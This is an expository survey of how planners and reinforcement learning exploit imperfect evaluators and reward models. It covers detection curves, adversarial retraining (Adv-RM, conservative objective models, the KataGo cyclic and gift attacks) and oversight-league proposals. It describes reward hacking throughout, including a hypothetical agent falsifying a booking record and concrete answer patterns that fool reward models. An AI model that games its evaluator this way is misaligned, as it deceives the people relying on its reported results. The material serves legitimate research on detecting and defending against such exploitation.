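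For the first evaluator, Tiwari and colleagues estimated how much of the gain came from style, a form of the shortcut learning described earlier. They rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The problems were much too hard for such a small model, which left little room for accuracy to improve.

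Two further experiments had similar outcomes. In *VeriGate* (2026), a step evaluator's scores rose rapidly while the accuracy of final answers barely changed. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that training rewards reached their maximum while accuracy on test questions was near zero.

Training labels can affect when such failures begin. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a step evaluator trained without human labels with a conventionally supervised one. During reinforcement learning, the policy began exploiting the unsupervised evaluator much later than the supervised one. When the researchers kept the supervised training procedure but used labels that followed the unsupervised evaluator's pattern, the most trivial kind of exploitation disappeared. They conclude that the weakness came mainly from the labels rather than the training method.

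Outcomes can also differ between repeated runs of the same experiment. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which a language model trained on maths problems, using a judge's yes-or-no verdicts as the reward. Training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the answers the judge wrongly accepted were empty.

There is less evidence on agents that use software tools. *Gaia2* (2026), a test of agents in simulated environments, used its evaluator as a reward for reinforcement learning. The agent learned to produce outputs that the evaluator's language-model judge wrongly accepted. *Gaia2* then added another check and reports no further exploitation in follow-up experiments.

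### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

A fixed test set measures accuracy on typical plans, but selection depends on the few plans with the highest scores. Suppose plan quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, except that one plan in 10,000 is plan D, with a quality of −10. One evaluator scores every plan, including plan D, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and it ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Another evaluator scores ordinary plans without error but puts plan D above everything else, and it ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly. The table gives the expected quality of the plan each evaluator selects.

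| Candidates | Evaluator with random errors | Evaluator that overrates plan D | Chance that the latter selects plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −4.9 | 63% |

The evaluator with near-perfect test accuracy works better when selecting from 100 plans but fails badly when selecting from 10,000. Its results improve and then worsen as the number of plans grows, like the gold score in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A test set of 1,000 pairs would probably not reveal this weakness, because it has an 82% chance of containing no example of plan D.

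*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models' accuracy rankings on three benchmarks with their rankings by results in best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.26 for best-of-N and between 0.03 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. All of these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were compared, so they are probably very imprecise.

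By contrast, the larger study, *RewardBench 2* (2025), compares benchmark accuracy with downstream results for 113 reward models and finds that accuracy strongly predicts best-of-N performance. For reinforcement learning, it also matters whether the reward model and the language model being trained come from the same family. Gao and colleagues likewise found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss perform equally well when used to select from 1,000 responses, regardless of their size or amount of training data.

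Test accuracy can be useful for ranking evaluators of similar design under moderate selection, since most of their errors are ordinary ones. High test accuracy doesn't show that an evaluator is reliable on rare plans or under much stronger selection. Tian and colleagues cut a world model's validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012 by recalculating some of its internal statistics, but the share of solved problems that the planner later lost rose from 7% to 10%.

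*EST-PRM* (2026) tested five step evaluators on 4,687 chains of reasoning, making small changes that should not have affected the scores, such as splitting the same reasoning into more steps. The evaluator that was most accurate on unmodified chains was not necessarily the most robust to these changes, and different evaluators had different weaknesses.

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart an evaluator's scores are, as well as on how it ranks outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that an evaluator that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. *SWE-RM* (2025) finds that, for coding agents, best-of-N results alone are not a sufficient test of an evaluator intended for reinforcement learning. The evaluator also has to separate good attempts from bad ones across tasks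 and give scores that match the real chance of success.

### How to detect the failure

The most direct test is to increase optimisation pressure and plot an independent measure of success against it. For the travel company, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of success that played no part in training. The company could ask the airline whether it has issued a ticket and check whether the traveller would arrive in time.
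2. Increase the pressure in stages, for example by choosing among 1, 2, 4 and 8 plans and so on, or by saving the planner at intervals during reinforcement learning.
3. Record the evaluator's score and the independent measure at each stage.
4. Look for the point at which the score keeps rising but success stops rising or falls.

For best-of-N, the company doesn't need to draw new plans for each stage. It can draw one pool of $N$ plans, measure the success of each, and sort them by score from lowest to highest. The plan in position $k$ is then the highest-scoring member of a random group of $n$ with probability

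$$\binom{k-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

The average success of all the plans, weighted by these probabilities, gives the expected result for any $n$ up to $N$. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used an estimator of this kind. It becomes less reliable as $n$ approaches $N$, because the result then depends on very few plans.

When a planner improves one plan over many rounds, Tian and colleagues recommend executing the current plan after every round and counting the problems that an earlier plan solves but the final plan does not. They suggest starting with about 50 problems. The planner's own score cannot replace this test. On Wall, its predicted cost distinguished successful plans from failed ones 51% of the time, where chance is 50%.

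The independent measure must not share the evaluator's errors, which rules out the company's own booking record. The rubric study used a reference panel and then confirmed the result on HealthBench, which was independent of both the panel and the training evaluators. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) built tasks for which a program can calculate the exact reward, both for a decision and for the reasons given. It defined seven evaluators, each with one deliberate fault, to compare their scores with the true reward for every output.

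*Checking the Checkers* distinguishes three shapes the curves can take. In a plateau, true success stalls while the score rises. In a divergence, true success falls. In a rebound, attempts to exploit the evaluator fail at first and become less common, then return and succeed. Rebounds can occur when the model being trained can modify the evaluator, so a healthy curve early in training does not rule out later failure.

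When scores diverge from actual success, a few comparisons can help find the cause. If a plan scores high on its predicted result but low on its actual result, the world model is at fault. If the actual result also scores high but the plan fails by the independent measure, the evaluator is wrong. To check for drift, the developer can test the evaluator again on plans from the original planner. If it is still accurate on those but not on newer plans, the planner must have started producing plans that the evaluator cannot judge accurately.

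The test must apply at least as much selection pressure as the agent will face in use. In the worked example, the evaluator that overrates plan D would pass a test with 100 candidates and fail badly with 10,000.

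## Whether the planner's own exploits, used as negatives, make the evaluator reliable

The bad plans a planner finds by searching for high scores are often missing from the evaluator's training data. A developer can collect them, train the evaluator to score them low, and let the planner search again. Researchers have tried versions of this with engineering designs, language models, world models for robots, and programs that play Go. Most of the evaluators became harder to exploit. The most thorough test was in Go, where new searches still found ways to beat the retrained programs.

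### The search-and-retrain loop

Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. Train the evaluator on the real plans and the current negatives.
2. Search for plans that the evaluator scores highly.
3. Work out which of those plans are bad.
4. Add the bad ones to the negatives and return to step 1.

The developer stops when the search no longer finds bad plans with high scores. Co-training also alternates between two models, but it usually aims to produce a good generator, and its simplest version treats every generated plan as a negative. In this method, the developer uses the search to find faults in the evaluator, and only plans that fail some check become negatives.

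For the travel company, the first search might find plan D, which falsifies the booking record. After retraining, plan D scores low, and the next search might find a plan that leaves the record alone but puts an invented ticket number in the traveller's calendar. Whether this process ever produces a reliable evaluator depends on four things.

The search has to find the exploits a later planner would find. A search much shorter than the planner's own will probably miss a rare exploit such as plan D, and the developer may then conclude that the evaluator is sound. The developer also needs a way to recognise exploits without using the evaluator, because an exploit is a plan the evaluator gets wrong.

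Each repair has to generalise to exploits that the search hasn't found yet. Suppose there are 1,000 exploits and the developer runs nine rounds. If each repair fixes only the exploit that prompted it, 991 remain, compared with about two if each repair fixes half of the remaining exploits. Retraining against new exploits must also not bring back old ones, so developers usually keep the negatives from earlier rounds.

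### Negatives made by climbing the evaluator's score

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) builds the search into ordinary training. The task is to design things such as proteins and robot bodies from a fixed set of past designs with measured values, without testing new designs along the way. The usual approach is to train an evaluator to predict the measured value, then adjust a design in small steps that raise its predicted value (*gradient ascent*). This tends to produce a strange design that the evaluator overrates.

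A *conservative objective model* produces such designs during training and lowers their scores. With $h$ for a design and $R$ for the evaluator, each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a design $h_0$ and its measured value $y$ from the data.
2. Take 50 steps of gradient ascent from $h_0$, each of the form $h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta \nabla_h R(h_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The design changes and the evaluator's parameters stay fixed. The final design, $h_{50}$, is the negative.
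3. Change the evaluator's parameters to reduce the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R(h_0) - y\right)^2 + \alpha\left(R(h_{50}) - R(h_0)\right).$$

The squared error keeps the scores of real designs accurate. The other term pushes the negative's score down and the real design's score up, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both pushes. Without the upward push, the scores of real designs would fall too.

To see what the loss does, suppose the evaluator can take any value at any design. Let $p(h)$ be the share of design $h$ in the data and $\mu(h)$ the share of searches that end there, which we treat as fixed. Minimising the loss for one design gives

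$$R(h) = y(h) + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\mu(h)}{p(h)}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a design worth 1 scores 0.5 if searches end there twice as often as it appears in the data, and 1.5 if they never end there. The correction depends on where searches end, whether or not the evaluator was wrong there. Nobody measures the true value of the negatives, so an excellent new design loses as much as a useless one.

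For a design outside the data, $p(h)$ is 0 and the formula sets no lower limit on the score. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust $\alpha$ during training, so that the negatives' scores are pushed down only until their average is at most a fixed amount above that of the real designs.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the designs that the search finds do not score higher on average than their true values. The proof assumes that neither the true value nor the score changes too abruptly between similar designs, and it uses an idealised model of how neural networks train. It also covers only searches like those in training, which start from a real design and take a limited number of steps. Trabucco and colleagues therefore use the same number of steps, 50, when they search for the final design. The guarantee would not cover a planner that searched longer or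 in another way. It also applies only to the average, so a rare design could still be badly overrated.

The method's developers tested it on seven design problems in 2021, and it came first or within one standard deviation of first on four. Its normalised average score was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary evaluator and 0.852 for gradient ascent on the average of several evaluators. Its largest gain was on a problem with 5,126 dimensions, the weights of a network that controls a hopping robot, where it did about 1.3 times as well as the best earlier method.

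When the task was to design the ant robot's body, the data already contained a design that scored 0.565, but ordinary gradient ascent ended at 0.293, which is the kind of failure the method was meant to prevent. The conservative model was the only method that improved on the best recorded design in all seven problems. On the three problems with discrete designs, such as DNA sequences, it did about as well as ordinary gradient ascent. All these figures are for the best of 128 proposed designs, picked after all of them were measured, whereas an agent that carries out only its top plan can't test the others before choosing.

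### Reward models trained on answers that fool them

A developer cannot nudge a written answer by a small amount as one can nudge the length of a robot's leg. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead used reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes exploits. Their method, Adv-RM, recognises an exploit by comparing two reward models. Let $R_1$ be the reward model under attack, $R_2$ another reward model, and $T(x)$ the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to question $x$. The attacker's reward for an answer $h$ is

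$$\begin{cases} R_1(x,h) - \lambda R_2(x,h) & \text{if } R_1(x,h) > T(x), \\ R_1(x,h) - C & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with the constant $C$ chosen so that the second case always pays less. Since $\lambda$ is typically greater than 1, the attacker looks mainly for answers that $R_2$ scores very low, as long as $R_1$ scores them above average.

A filter keeps the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. Each one forms a training pair with an ordinary answer that scored above average, with the ordinary answer labeled as better. About 1,000 such pairs join the original human comparisons, a new reward model trains from scratch on the combined data, and the attack starts again.

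Disagreement is a usable sign of a bad answer only when it is large. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the attacker's answers, with quality scored by a stronger reward model instead of humans.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. It succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer to an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one. The success rate was 100% for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for Llama-Nemotron-70B and 79% for Nemotron-340B. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-340B to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

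Bukharin and colleagues also tried to collect exploits by training a language model against the reward model for three times as long as is useful. This succeeded in only 18% to 24% of cases, because many of the resulting answers were still good apart from quirks such as heavy formatting. A planner's ordinary search may therefore be an inefficient source of negatives, even when the planner searches more than is useful.

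After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded. In later reinforcement learning, language models improved for two to three times as many steps before getting worse, although their best results rose only slightly. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as conventional training.

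Performance was best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and fell with more, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks. The method also misses any exploit that both reward models score highly. The researchers measured robustness by repeating their own attack, so when it failed after two rounds, the reward model may still have had weaknesses that this attack couldn't find.

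Other methods recognise exploits differently. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator corrupts a correct reasoning step and tries to get the evaluator to accept it. The generator's reward depends on both the evaluator's verdict and whether the altered step is really wrong, so training needs some access to the truth about which steps are wrong. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) adds an auditor, which estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. The attacker maximises the reward model's score plus a multiple of $\log A$, minus a penalty for drifting from ordinary language. If the auditor gives an answer a 1% chance of being genuine, the attacker's objective falls by 4.6 times that multiple, so the attacker does better with exploits the auditor misses.

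In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained on adversarially hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point, and another language model preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training reduced the drift further but made no significant difference to the preferences. However, a language model may be an unreliable judge of this. In the Adv-RM experiments, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron-70B, while people confirmed 83%. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also warns that the evaluator and the policy can settle on a form of exploitation that is merely better hidden.

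### World models trained for a planner

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares the planner's own exploits with another kind of adversarial example. The planner uses gradients to adjust a sequence of actions until the world model predicts a result close to the goal. It often finds actions that reach the goal in the world model but not in the simulator.

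One remedy, *online world modelling*, is a search-and-retrain loop. The planner makes a plan, the simulator executes it to establish what it really does, and that result is added to the training data.

The other, *adversarial world modelling*, uses neither the planner nor the simulator. It takes a recorded state $z$, action $a$ and next state $z'$, and looks for small changes to the state and action that make the prediction as bad as possible. With $f_\theta$ for the world model, the training objective is

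$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \left\lVert f_\theta(z + \delta_z,\, a + \delta_a) - z' \right\rVert^2\right],$$

where fixed limits keep $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ small. The model thus learns to predict nearly the same result when its inputs change slightly. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, with the cross-entropy method, a much slower search, for comparison.

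| Task | Gradient planner, original world model | After online training | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object (PushT) | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze (PointMaze) | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Two rooms (Wall) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Robot arm (Reacher) | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Online training, which uses the planner's own plans, helped in only one of three tasks, even with perfect labels. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main problem. The predicted distance to the goal had many small dips where gradient descent got stuck. Online training didn't remove them, but adversarial training smoothed them out and narrowed the gap between predicted and actual distance.

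Smoothing has a limit because slightly different actions sometimes have different results, and changes that were too large made planning worse. The explanation also applies only to planners that follow gradients. An agent that chooses among ten written itineraries cannot get stuck in such a dip, so more training data may help it more.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair in Go

Go is a favourable setting for the loop because the rules leave an opponent few options, a lost game clearly shows a mistake, and KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than people. KataGo combines tree search with a neural network that evaluates positions.

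Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this "cyclic" attack was harder to defend against than an earlier one that tricked KataGo into passing too soon. A hard-coded rule against early passes served as a defence against the earlier attack.

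KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.1% of the program's training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The retrained networks beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against these networks and also ran a search-and-retrain loop of their own:

1. Fine-tune KataGo with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stop improving.
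2. Fine-tune the adversary against the repaired KataGo, until it wins most games or reaches a limit on computation.
3. Repeat, for nine rounds in all.

In the table, visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move. It needs about 64 visits to play better than any human.

| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97 |
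| May 2023, trained on attack positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023, same defence for longer | Further fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| May 2024, with positions from both of these attacks added | New cyclic variant | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds of the loop | Last adversary from the loop | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds of the loop | Freshly trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
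| After nine rounds of the loop | The same fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training on cyclic positions could not have prepared it for this attack.

The nine-round loop met three of the four conditions for success. Adversaries were available in every round, the outcome of each game identified the exploits, and old repairs lasted, since the final network usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds when it had at least 16 visits. But the repairs did not generalise. The fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network, again found a cyclic attack. People see little difference between the variants and can defend against all of them, but KataGo apparently learned each one separately.

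The defences did make attacks harder to carry out and less reliable. The fresh adversary almost never won at 4,096 visits, and another also failed when KataGo searched deeply. *Beyond the Board*, from FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536. A developer with enough compute for deep search would get some protection, though the attack on the May 2024 network still won more than half its games at 65,536 visits.

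Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small patches, which seemed a plausible reason for its failure to recognize large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Playing at 65,536 visits, this program still lost 78% of its games to a fine-tuned cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that share its weaknesses.

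A comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the original attack, described two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concept, with a bug or two that adversarial training could fix, or there might be a new exploit however many problems were fixed. The later results fit the second possibility better, but they don't establish it, because nine rounds is a small number and nearly all the reliable attacks belong to one family.

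Tseng and colleagues note that defending a Go program against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might make it fully robust. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the repairs. They suggest more efficient ways to find attacks, training against a varied population of opponents, and defences that keep updating while the program is in use.

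A Go adversary responds to every move and aims only to make KataGo lose. A travel agent's planner finds exploits only as a side effect of looking for high scores, so ordinary planning may break a repaired evaluator more slowly than the Go results suggest. In most other respects Go should be the easier case, because the travel company has no equivalent of a game result to show that a confirmed booking is false.

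### Oversight leagues

In 2022 Paul Bricman proposed the *oversight league*, which applies the same loop to evaluators that judge whether an AI system's behaviour is what people want. People supply a fixed set of positive examples at the start. The agent trains on the evaluator's scores and supplies the negatives, which become harder to recognise as it improves. The evaluator also receives training signals of its own, which are supposed to keep it ahead of the agent.

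These extra signals could include exploits from earlier rounds and "contrastive dreams", which are inputs that the training procedure optimises directly, much like the negatives in a conservative objective model. The evaluator might also have to identify which stage of training an old exploit came from, so that it learns its own systematic blind spots. Bricman further suggests simulating several future rounds before each update and choosing updates that the agent cannot easily counter.

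The proposal rests on five assumptions:

1. Nobody will write down an exact formula for human values before powerful AI is in use, so the evaluator has to be an imperfect, learned one.
2. An agent above a certain level of ability can game any fixed evaluator, and one that improves consistently faster than its evaluator will eventually do so.
3. People cannot be the evaluators, because their abilities do not grow fast enough.
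4. There is a range in which the evaluator is ahead of the agent but the agent can still learn from it.
5. Even a small lead for the agent is catastrophic, because the agent can use it to make its advantage permanent.

The experiments are consistent with the claim that fixed evaluators are exploitable. Adv-RM found exploits in all three reward models it attacked, and new adversaries beat every repaired version of KataGo, at least at some search depths. The experiments do not test whether human values can be defined exactly. But Go has an exact definition of winning, and repeatedly finding exploits and training on them still left KataGo exploitable.

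People are too slow to label every plan in a large training run, but they recognise exploits that automatic evaluators miss. Human judges confirmed most of the Adv-RM attacks, and Go players can learn to defend against the cyclic attack. The assumption concerns agents much more capable than the ones in these examples, so it could still become true.

GANs are Bricman's main evidence that an agent can learn from an evaluator that stays slightly ahead. Work on adversarial training supports him but suggests that the evaluator's lead must stay within a narrow range. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a model to accompany a musician, warns that a discriminator that improves too quickly leaves the model without a useful signal. Bou and colleagues had to skip some of their judge's updates for the same reason. A league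 would therefore have to keep the evaluator ahead of the agent while limiting its lead.

These experiments don't show that a small lead for the agent is permanent. KataGo fell behind in each of the nine rounds and then learned to beat the adversary that had defeated it. But the adversary could only play Go, so it couldn't interfere with the retraining. If a small lead is permanent for agents that act in the world, the search-and-retrain loop is itself dangerous, because the evaluator learns from exploits that have already worked. The company would have to find every version of plan D in a simulation the agent could not escape.

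### Two objections to the league

The assumption about ability implies that evaluators can be ranked on a single scale, from easy to hard to game. A reader commenting on Bricman's post gave a counterexample. Suppose an agent can game a very strong evaluator, but a crude evaluator that almost any other agent can game has a rule for rejecting this agent's source code. The crude evaluator then resists the agent even though the stronger one doesn't. Bricman agreed that this was probably his most fragile assumption, though he wondered whether training would ever produce such an evaluator. He had also written that an evaluator might be ahead of an agent in some kinds of situation and behind in others, depending on how general their abilities are.

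In Go, the cyclic adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, so no ranking by strength predicts all three results. Within the nine-round loop, the results seemed to fit a single scale of strength, because later networks usually beat earlier adversaries and later adversaries beat earlier networks. A developer who looked only at those games would have judged the final network the most robust so far. The fresh adversary showed that beating every opponent from one line of training is weak evidence that a network will beat opponents from another.

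Another reader objected that many different evaluators fit the same positive examples, and that nothing in the scheme ensures that training produces the one people want. The evaluator may instead learn something that is easy to measure, such as what makes people press a "like" button rather than what they value. Bricman replied that the agent supplies an unlimited number of negatives, each of which rules out some wrong evaluators. He was not sure that this would be enough to make the evaluator match human preferences. He saw evidence both ways in GANs, which come close to reproducing data that nobody can define but whose output has visible flaws. He also considered letting the evaluator ask people for new positive examples.

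Adv-RM shows how widely reward models can disagree on unusual answers, even when they are trained on the same positives and negatives. In one experiment, two reward models differed only in the order of their training data. The attacker still found answers that one model scored above average and the other scored very low. A stronger reward model, used as the standard, put nearly all of these answers in the bottom 5%.

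More negatives help only if their labels reflect what people want. Suppose one travel evaluator has learned to reward valid journeys and another to reward records marked "confirmed". They agree on valid past bookings, but plan D would separate them if someone labelled it as bad for the right reason. However, Bricman expects the evaluator to estimate how human or how desirable a behaviour is, much like a GAN's discriminator. If plans are labelled bad just because the agent produced them, the agent's good plans are mislabelled too, and a third evaluator that rewards resemblance to past bookings fits the data better than either of the others.

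## Whether an agent needs an evaluator that withstands search

KataGo was still open to new exploits after nine rounds of attack and repair, so developers may have to work with evaluators that an extensive search can fool. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for safety. Some argue that a planner that maximizes the evaluator's score will find its errors, so the evaluator must be right even on plans built to fool it. Others think the evaluator only has to be right on realistic plans, because an agent can generate a few of those and choose among them.

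### The argument that the planner finds the errors

The case for a robust evaluator has four premises:

1. A learned evaluator overrates some bad plans.
2. The agent carries out the highest-scoring plan it finds.
3. The planner's search reaches some of the overrated plans.
4. At least one of those outscores every good plan that the search reaches.

If all four hold, the agent carries out a bad plan. The dispute is about how an agent uses the evaluator's scores and which plans its search reaches. Hardly anyone involved denies that evaluators make errors.

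The LessWrong post *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* asks where the pressure on an evaluator would come from. Unlike a chatbot, which has hostile users, an agent working alone has no obvious adversary. The questioner also suspects that this way of framing the problem is wrong, because a system that tries to break its own safety properties is already unsafe and its designers must have made an earlier mistake.

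The first answer is that the adversary is the planner. In this account, an agent uses tree search, a world model and an evaluator to pick the action with the best predicted outcome. If the evaluator mistakenly gives some strange outcome a very high value, the search is directed toward exactly that outcome, even if no part of the agent wants to cause harm.

This answer exempts language models and Gato, a model trained to imitate recorded behaviour, because neither had a planner. The answer dates from when ChatGPT had about 100 million users. Developers have since trained many language models by reinforcement learning on an evaluator's scores, so the exemption now covers fewer systems.

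Another participant replied that planning is a tool the agent uses, not a separate agent inside it. People build on methods that have worked before and avoid methods likely to mislead them, such as paying somebody to write the most convincing plan possible. They do not search all possible plans and accept whichever one they rate highest. An agent that chooses how to plan, and whose evaluator is right in ordinary circumstances, would have no reason to look for unusual plans that its evaluator misjudges.

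The two argued over an agent that has learned to want diamonds and would mistake a fake called a "liemond" for a diamond. The defender of robustness thought that making liemonds would be an obvious idea for a capable planner once it left its training environment and liemonds became possible. The critic asked why the agent would think of them at all. Training had rewarded thoughts about diamonds and how to produce them, so the agent would study geology before it studied the borderline cases of its own concept of a diamond. The critic accepted that the agent could try to exploit such errors, but did not accept that it would.

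### Optimisation without an adversary

Other answers in *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* do not assume an enemy. One describes a tabletop game in which the players discover that the rules let them mix bread, garlic and a weak healing potion into an enormous explosion. They kill the final boss at once, which ruins the battles the game master had planned. The players bear the game master no ill will and have only searched the rules harder than the person who wrote them.

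A further comment separates two meanings of robustness. In the strong sense, an evaluator withstands someone who tries to make plans bad while keeping their scores high. In the weaker sense, selecting strongly for the score still improves quality by a comparable amount. An agent choosing among its own plans needs only the weaker property. The comment adds that the two properties may coincide when score and quality compete for the same limited resource. For the travel company, a plan that puts all the effort into the booking record leaves none for finding a flight.

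One participant disagrees, offering people as proof that an agent can work without a robust evaluator. Human judgment is easy to fool. Suppose a genie optimised a 30,000-word book to convince its reader that it contained the solution to AI alignment. Few people who knew the book's origin would trust it, however convincing they found it. People get by because they do not seek out such books. Similarly, many inputs make current chatbots misbehave, but the chatbots do not steer themselves towards those inputs.

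This example shows only that an agent with a fallible evaluator can do well when its search is about as strong as a person's. An agent that compares millions of plans searches far harder than that.

### Reward the generator, or only sample from it

Two participants in the LessWrong exchange then compared two designs, which makes the dispute quantitative. Both designs start with a generator trained to produce realistic plans. In the first, the developer also rewards the generator for plans that the evaluator scores highly. In the second, the generator is trained only for realism, and the agent draws 10,000 plans from it and carries out the one with the highest evaluator score.

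Let $g(h)$ be the probability of plan $h$ under the realistic generator, $R(h)$ its score, and $w$ the weight on the score. With ideal training, the rewarded generator produces plan $h$ with probability

$$\pi(h) = \frac{g(h)\,e^{wR(h)}}{\sum_{h'} g(h')\,e^{wR(h')}}.$$

Suppose plan D, which falsifies the booking record, turns up once in $2^{20}$ realistic plans and scores 0.6 more than the others, which all score the same. A reward weight of $w$ then multiplies the odds of plan D by $e^{0.6w}$. The generator produces plan D 0.04% of the time at $w = 10$, 13% at $w = 20$, and 76% at $w = 25$. A developer who raised the weight in small steps would see almost nothing wrong until shortly before the generator failed.

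Sampling has a limit that is easier to calculate. Choosing among 10,000 plans applies 13.3 bits of optimisation pressure. The chance that a batch of $N$ plans contains plan D is

$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-20}\right)^N.$$

The table's last column gives the expected quality of the best ordinary plan, in standard deviations above the average, assuming quality is normally distributed and the evaluator ranks ordinary plans perfectly.

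| Plans sampled | Bits | Chance that plan D is among them | Quality of the best ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.01% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 1% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 9% | 4.4 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 63% | 4.9 |
| 3,000,000 | 21.5 | 94% | 5.1 |

Going from 10,000 samples to 3 million improves the best ordinary plan by 1.2 standard deviations and makes plan D almost certain to appear. The participant who proposed the comparison concluded more generally that if it takes $n$ bits of selection to bring out an adversarial plan, the agent can safely use slightly fewer than $n$. They added that $n$ might be so large that the limit never matters in practice.

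The chance that plan D has appeared at least once also grows with the number of decisions. With 10,000 samples per decision, it passes one half after 73 decisions, compared with 0.7% after 73 decisions with 100 samples each.

The limit also disappears if the developer retrains the generator on the plans the agent chose. After one round at 10,000 samples, plan D makes up about 1% of the plans that the generator learns to imitate, so the next batch of 10,000 will almost certainly contain it. The evaluator's score therefore shapes what the generator learns, even though the generator never receives that score as a reward.

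So the argument for sampling holds only under three conditions, which its supporters seldom state: the generator must produce overrated plans very rarely, the number of samples must stay well below one over that frequency, and the selected plans must not be fed back into training. Sampling also limits the agent to good plans that are no rarer than plan D, because any batch large enough to contain a rarer one will probably contain plan D as well.

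*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, rates alignment methods by how far the main system could exploit a helper model, such as an evaluator, and how much incentive it would have to do so. It rates imitation of people as low to medium risk, many other methods as high risk, and none as risk-free. The essay calls these ratings subjective, and they are based on argument rather than measurement.

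### What a planner learns from its evaluator

Many agents fall between the two designs. In *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, an evaluator (the critic) scores the behaviour of a policy (the actor) during training, and the policy then acts without searching for high scores. The LessWrong participants disagreed about whether such a policy would exploit the evaluator.

The defender of robustness argued that the scores carry information about the evaluator's faults into the policy. If the evaluator overvalues blue diamonds, training reinforces actions that obtain them more strongly, and the policy acquires circuits related to blueness. In a new environment with a bucket of blue paint, a clever and flexible policy may start painting diamonds. The policy will copy the evaluator's preferences imperfectly and so miss some exploits, but there is no reason to expect its errors to exactly cancel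 the evaluator's.

The critic's example was counterfeit money. If the agent never counterfeited money in training, the evaluator never scored it for doing so, and no update made the agent more inclined to try. The high score the evaluator would have given counterfeit money would then be irrelevant. Training did reward working for pay, so the agent would do that.

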